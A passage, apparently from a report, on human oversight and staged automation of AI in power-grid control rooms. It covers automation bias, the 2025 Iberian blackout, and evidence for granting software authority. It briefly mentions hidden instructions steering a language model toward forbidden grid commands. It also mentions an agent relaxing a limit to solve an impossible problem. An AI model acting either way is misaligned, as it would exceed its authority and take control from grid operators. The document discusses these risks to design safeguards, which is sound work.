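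Protection relays add another layer of defense because they disconnect endangered equipment regardless of what the control software has ordered. But they protect equipment rather than customers' supply. If an overloaded line is a city's last connection, the relay will still disconnect it to prevent damage, which blacks out the city.

Relays also lose much of their value if the same attacker can reach them, as happened at two Polish sites. In its 2024 comments, NERC suggested that AI could automatically adapt protection settings to changing conditions. This could suit a grid whose flows change quickly, but it would give AI influence over the equipment that is supposed to contain its mistakes. It would be safer to let the software choose only among a few groups of settings that engineers have already tested.

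Finally, the connection can be limited to certain commands. The software might be able to set a plant's output between 300 and 400 MW but have no command for shutting the plant down, changing a relay or raising a line's rating. A hidden instruction that caused a language model to try any of these would then have no effect on the equipment.

All these restrictions also limit what the software can do in a real emergency. If a storm required moving 400 MW away from the two lines, software capped at 200 MW could move only half of that and would have to leave the rest to the control-room operator, who would then have less time to act.

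## Judging whether human supervision adds safety

Human approval makes the grid safer if control-room operators stop dangerous actions that the software and its automatic checks let through. An operator who approves everything follows the procedure but adds no safety. But operators who do intervene also reject some sound actions and approve others too late. NERC wants a person to have the final input in real-time decisions, but the human-factors chapter of its 2024 white paper warns that human-in-the-loop operation may exist in name only.

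### What a person can add

Control-room operators have information that the software lacks. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes early signs of trouble that experienced staff notice: voltage may respond oddly to a routine switching action, or the grid may drift from what planners predicted the day before. Staff at power plants and local network companies also telephone when their own equipment behaves strangely. Developers could program software to watch for the first two signs, but they would struggle to prepare it for everything a caller might say. Such calls help only if operators act on them, which FirstEnergy's operators failed to do in 2003.

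People may also cope better with situations nobody planned for, since they can reason from how a grid works and recognise when a simulation makes no sense. EPRI doubts that system operators can rely on this ability as much as they used to. Control-room operators developed their instincts on grids dominated by large spinning generators, and those instincts are an incomplete guide to a grid full of solar plants and batteries, which can fail with less warning. Existing training simulators can't reproduce the new behaviour well, so operators may be as unprepared for an unfamiliar failure as the software is.

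Coordination with neighbouring control rooms is another reason to keep people in the control room. A neighbour may object to a remedial action, explain why and suggest another. Two companies can program their systems to exchange requests, but only the kinds of request they foresaw. This is a good argument for having people on shift, but a weaker one for having them approve every action, because most small adjustments don't affect a neighbour.

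Accountability can make human supervision more or less safe. Someone who has to explain a decision afterwards may check it more carefully, and the law requires effective oversight of some AI systems. But an operator who expects more blame for a bad action than for doing nothing may reject an action the grid needs.

### Why people miss the software's mistakes

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. Automation also takes away the routine work that kept the operator in practice. When it fails, the operator has to handle a difficult situation with less skill and less knowledge of what has just happened.

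In the two-line example, the control-room operator had five minutes to respond to a fault. Suppose software has handled such faults for two years and then stops working halfway through one. The operator must first find out which plants the software has already told to change their output, and by how much. If that takes two minutes, three remain for a decision the operator may not have made since the last training course.

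People who only watch a process tend to lose what engineers and psychologists call situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They lose it because they no longer have to work out the state of the grid before acting.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to modern AI and add several reasons why approval can fail even when the person is paying attention:

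- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong.
- Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. Approval software normally shows its recommendation first.
- Approval fatigue sets in when people have to confirm one action after another and stop looking closely at what they confirm.

A control-room operator who approves one action every five minutes makes 144 approvals in a twelve-hour shift. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the operator will encounter an error about once in seven shifts. The operator would find it hard to pay the same attention to each of the roughly 1,000 approvals in between.

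Mitchell and colleagues argue a position about AI agents in general, and some of their evidence comes from programmers and people writing essays. Control-room operators are formally trained and work in teams, which may protect them somewhat. The same habits could well develop in a control room, but this evidence is not enough to estimate how many errors its staff would miss.

### Counting what a review catches and what it costs

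Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer with enough time catches 6 of the wrong ones but also rejects 3% of the 990 good ones. Four errors pass, and the grid loses about 30 sound actions. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The review has removed more than half of the errors, although five out of six rejections were mistakes. It is worthwhile if

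6 × cost of a wrong action > 30 × cost of losing a sound action,

so a wrong action has to cost more than five times as much as a lost one. If losing a sound action means paying £5,000 for redispatch, the review costs £150,000, and it pays for itself if the average wrong action would have cost more than £25,000. An error that could black out a city easily passes that test. An easily corrected error in ordering balancing energy may not.

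Under time pressure, one reviewer may approve nearly everything, catching 1 error and rejecting 1% of the good actions. Another may reject anything unfamiliar, catching 4 errors but rejecting 10% of the good actions. A third may check as carefully as before but approve 10% of the good actions too late to be useful.

| Review | Errors that pass | Sound actions lost | Worthwhile if a wrong action costs more than |
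|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 4 | 30 | 5 times a lost one |
| Hurried, approves nearly everything | 9 | 10 | 10 times a lost one |
| Hurried, rejects the unfamiliar | 6 | 99 | 25 times a lost one |
| Careful, but some approvals come too late | 4 | 126 | 21 times a lost one |

In an emergency, losing a sound action can also cost far more than £5,000, because that action might have prevented a blackout. If losing a sound action does as much harm as carrying out a wrong one, even the careful review does more harm than good.

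Better software makes review harder to justify. If only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewer is as accurate as before, reviewing 1,000 recommendations prevents 0.6 errors on average and still loses 30 sound actions. For the review to break even, a wrong action would have to do 50 times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. The reviewer would probably also become less accurate after seeing so few errors.

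The benefit also depends on what other checks have already caught. Suppose a power-flow program blocks 8 of the original 10 errors before the reviewer sees them. A reviewer who can catch 6 of the 10 alone might catch both of the remaining errors or neither, and will probably catch neither if they look at the same line loadings as the program. The reviewer would be more useful checking what the program cannot, such as whether a neighbouring grid operator is about to switch a line.

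A system operator can measure how well its staff review recommendations by mixing wrong ones with good ones in a training simulator and counting how many of each the staff reject. If they catch 30 of 50 wrong recommendations, their true catch rate is probably between about 45% and 75%. A control room could get this rough estimate within months. The rate on the job may be lower, because staff who know they are being tested will be more alert than on a quiet night shift.

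### Studies of grid operators

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, studied GridOptions, TenneT's tool for planning switching a day ahead. All eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT, answered questions about trust in AI and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Three of them later rated the tool after carrying out broader tasks while the researchers recorded what they did. The researchers chose two of them for their excellent results in the first session and the third for weaker results.

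| Measure | Operators | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI | 8 | 69 |
| Ease of use | 3 | 92 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

Four operators completed every task without help, and the others finished after asking questions, so the tool is evidently easy to use. But with a workload score of zero, the tasks were probably too easy to show how operators would manage on a difficult day.

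Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tasks included a poor recommendation, so the study does not show whether the operators would have noticed one. The last step was to open the substation drawing and see exactly which switches would move, but operators sometimes skipped it because they already knew the answer. That could be a sign of expertise or the start of habitual approval. Two of the five researchers worked for TenneT.

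GridOptions may limit automation bias, because an operator who has to compare several schedules cannot simply accept or reject one. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, want to go further and let information flow in both directions. They held two sessions in TenneT's control room, where operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. Decisions depended heavily on how much time the operators had and how uncertain the forecast was, so the researchers designed a different form of collaboration for each timescale:

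- After an unexpected outage, the operator first sets limits on the search, such as one region and an answer within five minutes. The software then looks for a solution within those limits.
- For congestion later the same day, the operator and the software build a series of plans and refine them in several rounds. The software warns the operator if conditions move outside what a plan can handle.
- For the next day, they compare forecasts that disagree and look for a plan that works in more than one of them.

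The design for unexpected outages is promising because the operator contributes knowledge before seeing an answer, which should weaken anchoring. It also takes time that the operator may not have. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), the thesis behind this work, describes operators who already search through scattered tools and accept worse solutions when time runs short. The two sessions helped the researchers design the collaboration but did not test whether it leads to better decisions.

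Opinion surveys are even weaker evidence. A Nordic questionnaire in 2026 had 15 respondents. If, hypothetically, 12 of them agreed with a statement, the true share among all their colleagues could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure what operators believe about human approval, not how many errors they catch.

A far more informative experiment would give the same grid problems to operators alone, to software alone and to operators using the software. Published examples are hard to find. In other fields, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the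 AI alone. Adding a person to good grid software could therefore make its decisions worse, though the result may not carry over to trained control-room staff.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal is a harder test of human supervision because operators had been intervening all morning. A panel of 49 experts published its final report on 20 March 2026. According to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, the blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

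Voltage on Spain's 400 kV grid began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. Shortly after noon, power also started to oscillate between different parts of the grid. The Spanish and French system operators responded with measures from a common protocol, reducing exports from Spain to France and reconnecting lines within Spain.

These measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. They left many lines carrying less power, and lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which pushes voltage up. Voltage was too low during the oscillations, so operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage.

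The times and amounts below come from the briefing and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation, mainly within Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation, between large areas of the European grid |
| By 12:32:00 | The oscillations have died down and voltage is below 420 kV, but it starts to rise again |
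| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
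| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects, and the grid collapses |

Each loss of generation made the next more likely. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 megavars while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 after its output fell to 50 MW, so voltage rose when the grid needed the plant to absorb more. Plants that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power altogether. Some had protection set to disconnect them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the delay needed to let a brief peak pass.

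### Which voltage controls depended on people

Control-room operators in Spain connect and disconnect shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service. According to the briefing, operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching takes too long.

Other controls were automatic but too slow, too weak or badly set. Transformers that adjust voltage automatically typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before acting, according to EPRI, so that they do not react to every brief change. Conventional power plants were supposed to regulate voltage continuously, but several provided less reactive power than the rules required. Only ten such plants were providing this service, with few in the south, where voltage was rising, according to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a lecture by an engineer at Imperial College London.

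EPRI's review shows that the manual controls created a lot of work. Operators carried out more than 100 switching actions that affected voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two settings on a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. Contingency analysis typically runs only every few minutes, so the operators may have been changing the grid faster than their software could check whether it was still secure. Too much manual work, like too little, can cause operators to lose situational awareness.

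EPRI also asks why operators did not start more hydroelectric plants, which can steady both voltage and oscillations, but it does not know whether there was a good reason. Iberdrola and Endesa, two companies with power plants in Spain, paid for the review and have an interest in how much blame falls on the system operator. EPRI worked from the panel's earlier factual report, not the final one.

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, denies that it failed. Bialek reports that Spain's energy regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and power companies in April 2026.

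### Whether faster automatic control would have helped

Voltage began its final rise at 12:32:00, and the first large group of generators disconnected 57 seconds later. At the earlier pace of one action every 25 seconds, operators would have had time for two actions, even if they had recognised the danger at once. Even a local controller without AI could have done more, by connecting a reactor whenever the measured voltage stayed above a limit for a few seconds.

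The final report supports more automation of this kind, although accounts of its advice differ. Power Magazine writes that the panel wants system operators to control shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes the advice more cautiously, saying that operators should analyse the possible approaches in detail and consider a common European one.

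It is harder to say whether automatic reactors would have prevented the blackout. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the chain of disconnections. Because this result concerns the amount of reactive power available, it does not establish that switching the existing reactors faster would have been enough. Voltage has to be controlled locally, and some of the reactors may have been in the wrong place. The panel also found that the collapse had several causes and that no single one explains it.

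Some automatic functions made matters worse while working as designed. Bialek explains that falling frequency triggered load shedding, which disconnected customers who had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further. The panel wants emergency schemes that respond to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency. It also recommends that wind and solar plants regulate voltage where possible, and that Spain keep its 400 kV grid within the European range of 380 to 420 kV. Spain had allowed up to 435 kV, which left almost no margin before plants disconnected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the recommended solutions as "already technologically deployable".

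People had several hours to make the grid safer, although human approval would not have helped in the last minute. The night before, one of the two generators that Red Eléctrica had chosen to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable. EPRI found that nobody scheduled a replacement. If software had flagged the gap and proposed another plant, a person would have had plenty of time to decide.

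The measures against the oscillations are harder to judge. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that they came from a protocol system operators had developed over years of experience, and that they worsened the high voltage. Software that followed the same protocol would have made the same mistake faster. Simulating the voltage before each step might have revealed the problem to the operators or the software, provided the simulation represented the solar plants correctly.

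People were indispensable once the grid had collapsed. They restarted power plants in separate areas and brought in power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain failed, so operators re-energized those areas from neighbouring ones. Telephone systems at power plants and local network companies failed, which slowed the work. Portugal had its whole transmission grid back at 00:22 and Spain at about 04:00.

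The panel wants system operators, local network companies and power plants to practise restoration together at least once every three years. By Bainbridge's argument, that may not be often enough. Few control-room operators will ever restart a national grid for real, so almost all their skill at it has to come from exercises.

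## Moving a function from advice to automatic action

A system operator that finds little value in human approval for a particular function can give the software more authority in stages, requiring new evidence at each stage and taking the authority back if results get worse. Distribution utilities have already done this with software that restores power after a fault.

### How distribution utilities automated restoration

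When a tree brings down part of a local line, everyone on that line may lose power, even though only one section is damaged. Restoration software uses sensors to find the damaged section and opens the switches on both sides of it. It then closes a normally open switch to a neighbouring line, which supplies the undamaged sections.

NSTAR, which served about 1.1 million customers in and around Boston, automated service restoration in three modes, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014). In Mode 1, control-room operators planned the switching and carried it out remotely. In Mode 2, software used simulation to plan the switching, and an operator had to validate the plan before any switch moved. In Mode 3, the software acted alone. NSTAR tested all 166 of its restoration loops in Mode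 2 and moved them to Mode 3 in 2013. It had already used remote switching for years, which spared more than 300,000 customers an outage over four years, according to an earlier account from the GridWise Architecture Council.

The department collected results from 266 restoration operations at several utilities between April 2013 and March 2014.

| | Operator approves | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
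| Customers expected to have a lasting outage without the software | 230,388 | 231,799 |
| Customers who had one | 148,917 | 104,781 |
| Reduction in customers affected | 35% | 55% |
| Reduction in total minutes without power | 47% | 53% |

Automatic restoration typically took less than a minute, and restoration with approval took five minutes or more. Part of the gap in customers affected arises because the industry counts only outages of five minutes or longer. Measured in minutes without power, the advantage of full automation shrinks from 20 percentage points to six. The utilities also had different equipment and networks, so approval was not the only difference between the two groups. The figures also leave out wrong switching operations, which matter most when deciding whether to remove approval.

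CenterPoint, a Houston utility, still required approval in 2014. It wanted more experience with its switches and central software, and planned to try full automation on a few substations and lines first. Other utilities had problems that a test of the algorithm alone would have missed. NSTAR found gaps in its radio coverage, and Southern Company needed 20 templates for its different line layouts instead of the two or three that vendors first offered.

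Transmission is a harder case. When restoration software acts, customers have already lost power, so a failed attempt often leaves them no worse off. On a transmission grid that meets the N-1 rule, customers usually still have power when a remedial action begins, and a wrong action can cause an outage. Switching one transmission line also changes flows across a region, whereas a local line has only a few possible connections to its neighbours. Local faults are much more common, so distribution utilities gather evidence faster. Still, the method has been used on a 69 kV network, between distribution and transmission, which Electric Energy Online describes as the first use at that level.

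### Eight steps

A transmission system operator needs more steps than NSTAR's three modes. The signatories in the third column are suggestions, because the law mostly leaves that choice to the system operator. There are exceptions, such as in North America, where the coordinator must approve remedial action schemes.

| Step | Evidence needed to go on | Who signs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
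| 1. Choose one function | A list of the actions, equipment and companies involved | Head of system operation | Staff disagree about where the function ends |
| 2. Rank it | The worst credible result and the time needed to reverse it | Operations, protection and security engineers | An incident is worse than the ranking allowed |
| 3. Define the operating envelope | Studies at its edges and just beyond them | Planning engineers, affected neighbours and coordinators | The grid leaves the envelope often or without warning |
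| 4. Run in shadow mode | Enough live decisions, checked independently | A test team separate from the developers | Unsafe, late or missing answers |
| 5. Use in advisory mode | Reasons for accepting and rejecting advice | Control-room manager | Operators know something the software does not, or accept planted errors |
| 6. Act after a veto window | Proof that operators can stop a wrong action in time | Head of system operation | Vetoes come too late, or nobody looks |
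| 7. Act alone | All earlier evidence and a tested handover | The executive who answers for the grid | Results differ from the software's prediction |
| 8. Review or withdraw | Results and drills since the last review | A reviewer from outside the project | More errors or slower takeovers |

The first step is to define the function narrowly, because "congestion management" is too broad to test. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) lists checking switching programs and executing operating procedures as separate candidates for automation. A system operator could let software check a switching program without letting it operate a breaker.

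### Ranking the function

Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, describe one way to rank a function. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed Cognito for utilities that are considering AI. The utility places each use on two scales:

- The consequence level is Low, Moderate, High or Highest. A failure at the lowest level wastes some effort, and one at the highest could cause cascading outages.
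- The readiness level is Ready Now, Emerging or Future State. Future State means that nobody has used the technology significantly in operation, and that wide use is probably more than three to five years away.

AI that adjusts protection settings and reroutes power by itself falls in the Highest and Future State classes. The utility then scores the possible harm from 0 to 5 in each of nine categories: lost supply, outage duration, safety, equipment damage, privacy, data loss, cost, reliability statistics and reputation. A total of up to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 to 45 is high.

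Adding the scores can hide a severe danger. Software that scores 5 for lost supply, outage duration and safety, and 0 for everything else, has a total of 15 and counts as low risk. A real blackout would score in other categories too, but privacy and data loss have little to do with opening a breaker, so their low scores keep the total down. Letting the worst single score set the level would be safer. Cognito also has no separate score for reversibility. The system operator should add one, based on how long it takes to undo the action and whether that also undoes the harm.

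Many of the ratings assume that a person reviews the output. Jones and colleagues rate software that plans work orders and switching sequences as Low, partly because staff have plenty of time to check the plan. A utility that removes this check has to rate the function again. It should also complete Cognito's optional section on the risks of carrying on without AI, because otherwise nobody compares the software's errors with those people already make.

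### What a scale of automation adds

Consequence levels describe harm, while automation levels describe how much the software does without a person. VDE's *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung*, from the German association of electrical engineers, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars to grid control:

- Level 0: people decide and switch equipment remotely.
- Level 1: software informs them (1a) or suggests an action (1b).
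- Level 2: a person starts a function, which then runs without further approval.
- Level 3: the function starts by itself when a condition that people set in advance is met.
- Level 4: automation covers normal operation and common faults, and a person steps in for rare disturbances.
- Level 5: the grid needs no control-room operator.

VDE published the scale in 2020, and a team was revising it four years later, according to *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024). The original version reported nothing above level 3 in use. It put congestion management on transmission grids at level 1b because software suggested redispatch and a person normally approved it.

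| Function | Cognito, for AI | VDE, for existing software |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of demand and renewable output | Moderate, Ready Now | 1a |
| Switching sequences for planned work | Low, Ready Now or Emerging | 2 |
| Protection and automatic response to faults | Highest, Future State | 3 |

The entries in the last row appear to conflict because VDE classifies fixed schemes that have run for decades, while Cognito covers AI that would adapt its response to changing conditions. The automation level alone is therefore a poor guide to risk, since a relay and a learned controller can both be at level 3 but need very different evidence.

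VDE's scale goes straight from advice to functions that run without further approval. Older scales have a step in between. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains that at one of Sheridan's levels, the person has a limited time to decline before the computer acts.

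A higher level of automation is not necessarily better. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) considers the grades of automation used for trains, which go up to unattended operation, and rejects the top grades as a goal for control rooms. It argues that an assistant should leave operators in control and strengthen their expertise, and that having them supervise automation is not enough to do this. A system operator that accepts this argument can stop at step 5.

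### Setting the envelope and testing inside it

The operating envelope lists the permitted actions, the grid conditions for each, and the maximum age of the data. It must also define what happens when the software finds no solution. Zhang and colleagues, in their A-CPES framework for AI agents, warn that an agent may relax a limit to make an impossible problem solvable, which would exceed its authority. The envelope should require a handover in such cases, and an independent command check should enforce it.

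In shadow mode, only the control-room operator's decision takes effect, so nobody sees what the software's choice would have done. The test team has to simulate both choices from the same starting point and classify each disagreement by whether the software's choice was better, worse or no different. Operators should not see the software's answers during this stage, because they might be influenced by them. Shadow mode also reveals late and missing answers, which can easily go unnoticed in a simulator running on clean data.

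Advisory mode also draws on the operators' knowledge. When an operator rejects advice for a reason the software did not take into account, the developers can add that information or narrow the envelope. Zhang and colleagues would not move an agent beyond this stage until the system operator can explain why people accepted or rejected its advice. Acceptance alone is weak evidence that the advice was good, because automation bias can lead people to accept bad advice. Some AI agents for distribution grids have reached a similar stage. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, a German research institute, reported in 2025 that three large distribution companies were evaluating its assistant for grid operation.

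During the veto stage, the software acts unless an operator stops it. The veto window can be no longer than the time available to correct the grid problem, minus the time needed for the action and for a fallback if the action fails. When no operator vetoes an action, the software may have been right, or nobody may have been watching. Utilities can distinguish between the two by planting errors in a training simulator and checking whether operators veto them.

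### How many decisions count as proof

By the rule used earlier for emergencies, a clean record of *n* independent decisions shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, because the remaining 5% is one in 20.)

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the software must make 30,000 decisions without a failure. At one decision every five minutes, that takes about 104 days. To show a rate below 1 in 100 for an emergency that happens ten times a year, it must handle 300 emergencies without a failure, which takes 30 years.

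Even in the routine case, software that makes 105,120 decisions a year and fails once in 10,000 will fail about ten times a year. That may be acceptable for ordering balancing energy but not for switching a city's last connection. If the software fails once during the test, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the team would need about 47,000 decisions, or 165 days.

Decisions five minutes apart are also correlated, because the same lines are usually out of service and the weather has hardly changed. Twelve correct answers in an hour may therefore be little better evidence than one. If only one decision an hour counts as new evidence, collecting 30,000 takes 3.4 years. A test from June to mid-September would also include no winter conditions.

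Frequent updates also make it harder to gather enough evidence. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, each version makes only about 26,000 decisions and never reaches 30,000. The system operator can keep one version for longer, or accept some of the old evidence after showing that the new version behaves the same in a large set of stored cases. Zhang and colleagues propose treating the degree of autonomy like a protection relay setting and checking it again whenever the agent's tools or memory change. They also want the evidence for promotion to come from rare conditions rather than accumulated running hours. They do not report a trial of this framework.

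### What simulation and replay can add

Replay feeds the recorded measurements of a past event into the software, with the missing readings, late alarms and wrong breaker positions that simulator designers tend to forget. The replay is realistic only until the software chooses a different action from the operator's. After that, a simulator has to calculate how the grid would have responded. The test team also needs to withhold some events from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the software until it passes every test.

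In a simulator, engineers can also add faults, such as a breaker that does not move or a plant that does not respond. Georgia Power built a simulator that was independent of both its control system and its restoration software. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the simulator removed the need for field trials, and the company also used it to train operators.

The limit is the kind of emergency that the simulator leaves out. Suppose software handles 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which bounds its failure rate at 0.1% for emergencies like these. If 5% of real emergencies are of a kind the simulator does not contain, and the software might fail in all of them, the overall bound is

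0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

Another million simulated cases of the familiar kinds would reduce this only to about 5%. The team would gain much more by finding out what the missing 5% look like, for example by studying near misses on other grids.

Sharing real events would help too. Ten system operators that each had ten emergencies a year could together collect 300 in three years, instead of the 30 each would collect alone, provided they used the same software on similar grids. Confidentiality makes this difficult. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a presentation from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, lists non-disclosure agreements as the reason grid data are not available for training AI. It also lists extreme cases that AI has never been trained on.

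### Handing control back to people

A handover to an operator has to work when the software is unavailable, wrong or too slow, the three kinds of failure that Jones and colleagues ask utilities to plan for. The operator needs enough warning to notice the problem, find out what the software has already done, decide what to do, and complete the action. If these steps take one, two, one and ten minutes respectively, the software must give at least 14 minutes' warning. It can give that warning when a storm approaches the edge of its operating envelope, but not when its server crashes, so a safe default has to start without waiting for anyone.

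VDE names three possible fallbacks: a safe operating state, a second automatic system, and trained staff who take over. The right safe state depends on the function. Automatic generation control usually falls back to holding its last settings. That would be dangerous on the two parallel lines if they carried 1,200 MW and relied on the software to order redispatch after a fault. The safe default there is to start reducing the flow to 1,000 MW immediately, which takes ten minutes at 20 MW a minute. If a line trips during that time, the reduction will still finish within the 15 minutes for which the other line can carry the extra flow.

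The failed software cannot send the command for this default. The plants could instead store a fallback schedule and switch to it if they receive no signal from the control room for, say, 30 seconds. A short communication fault would then sometimes trigger unnecessary redispatch, which is one drawback of running the lines closer to their limits.

The system operator needs enough staff to take over the work when the software stops. If the software makes 40 changes an hour in a storm and one person can safely make ten, four people are needed to replace it. The system operator can keep that many on call, or choose a default that makes the grid simpler and more conservative, so fewer changes are needed. Functions that share a server may fail together, so the system operator has to add up their workloads.

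Staff also need to practise. Zhang and colleagues propose regular drills in which the system operator withdraws the agent and measures whether the people on duty can take over in the time the grid allows. Like Bainbridge, they expect manual skill to fade while the automation runs smoothly, and they add that this loss would not appear in the agent's own performance figures. Live drills are safest on quiet days, when they are a poor test of how crews would handle difficult conditions, so crews also need to practise those in a simulator. If crews take too long, the system operator should narrow the envelope until they can take over in time.

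### When to withdraw authority

The system operator should write the rules for withdrawal before the software acts alone, because people who have come to depend on it will find reasons to keep using it. Any control-room operator should be able to switch it off without asking permission, but only the person who signed for step 7 should be able to switch it back on.

Error counts are slow to reveal a problem. Software with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 that makes 8,640 decisions in a 30-day month will fail 0.86 times on average. It would have two or more failures by chance in about one month in five, so a count of two is weak evidence of a higher failure rate. Four or more would occur by chance in only about 1% of months and would justify withdrawal. A single serious failure, such as a command outside the envelope, should end automatic action immediately, whatever the average.

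The system operator can withdraw automatic control without switching the software off, either by returning it to advisory mode or by restricting it to fewer hours, actions or lines. The system operator must first move the grid to a state that people can manage at their own speed.

### One switching decision on the two lines

Suppose the third line between the windy region and the city is back from maintenance. The system operator normally keeps it open, because with all three lines connected a short circuit would draw more current than some older breakers can interrupt. If one of the two main lines trips, this danger disappears. The other main line then carries the full 1,200 MW, which it can do for 15 minutes. Closing the third line would divert 30% of that, leaving 840 MW on the main line and putting 360 MW on the third. (The details are invented.)

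A fixed scheme could make this decision. VDE lists event-triggered switching sequences as already in use on transmission grids. More complex software goes through the same steps, but each additional action it may choose adds cases to test.

1. **Function.** The software may close the third line after one main line trips. It may not reopen the line, order redispatch or recall a repair crew.
2. **Ranking.** If the action and its fallback both fail, the city loses 1,200 MW. If the software energizes the line while a crew is working on it, someone may die. A plausible Cognito score is 5 each for lost supply, safety, reliability statistics and reputation, 4 for cost, 3 each for duration and equipment, and 0 for privacy and data. The total of 30 is medium risk, but the safety score alone justifies treating the function as high risk.
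3. **Envelope.** The total flow is at most 1,200 MW. Breaker contacts and current measurements agree that exactly one main line is out. The data are less than ten seconds old, no work permit is open on the third line, and the voltages on both sides of its breaker are closely enough aligned to connect. The software gets one attempt. In North America, the reliability coordinator would probably have to approve the design as a remedial action scheme.
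4. **Shadow mode.** If a main line trips twice a year, 300 real cases would take 150 years. Instead, the software calculates every five minutes what it would do if a line tripped at that moment, and a separate program checks the answer, including stability. A full year covers every season and gives 105,120 answers. This tests the calculation but not the breaker. Staff can close the third line themselves whenever a main line is out for planned work, but 30 successful closings would only show that the breaker fails less than about 10% of the time. The fallback therefore has to cover a stuck breaker.
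5. **Advisory mode.** After a trip, the software recommends closing the line and the control-room operator does it. In the simulator, crews also face cases in which the permit database is wrong, and the control-room manager signs only if they catch enough of them.
6. **Veto window.** The fallback is the city power plant, which needs ten of the 15 minutes. The operator gets two minutes to stop the action, and closing the line and checking the result takes one more. Two minutes remain as a margin.
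7. **Acting alone.** The software closes the line within seconds. If the flow on the main line has not fallen below 1,000 MW after one minute, a separate program starts the city plant, with four minutes to spare.
8. **Review.** The reviewer examines every real trip, repeats the tests after any change to the breakers or the grid model, and checks the results of the takeover drills. An attempt to energize the line during a work permit returns the function to advisory mode the same day. The operator then has five minutes to act before the city plant has to start. If the drills show that the crews need longer than that, the system operator has to lower the normal flow to 1,000 MW and pay for another 200 MW of redispatch whenever the wind is strong.
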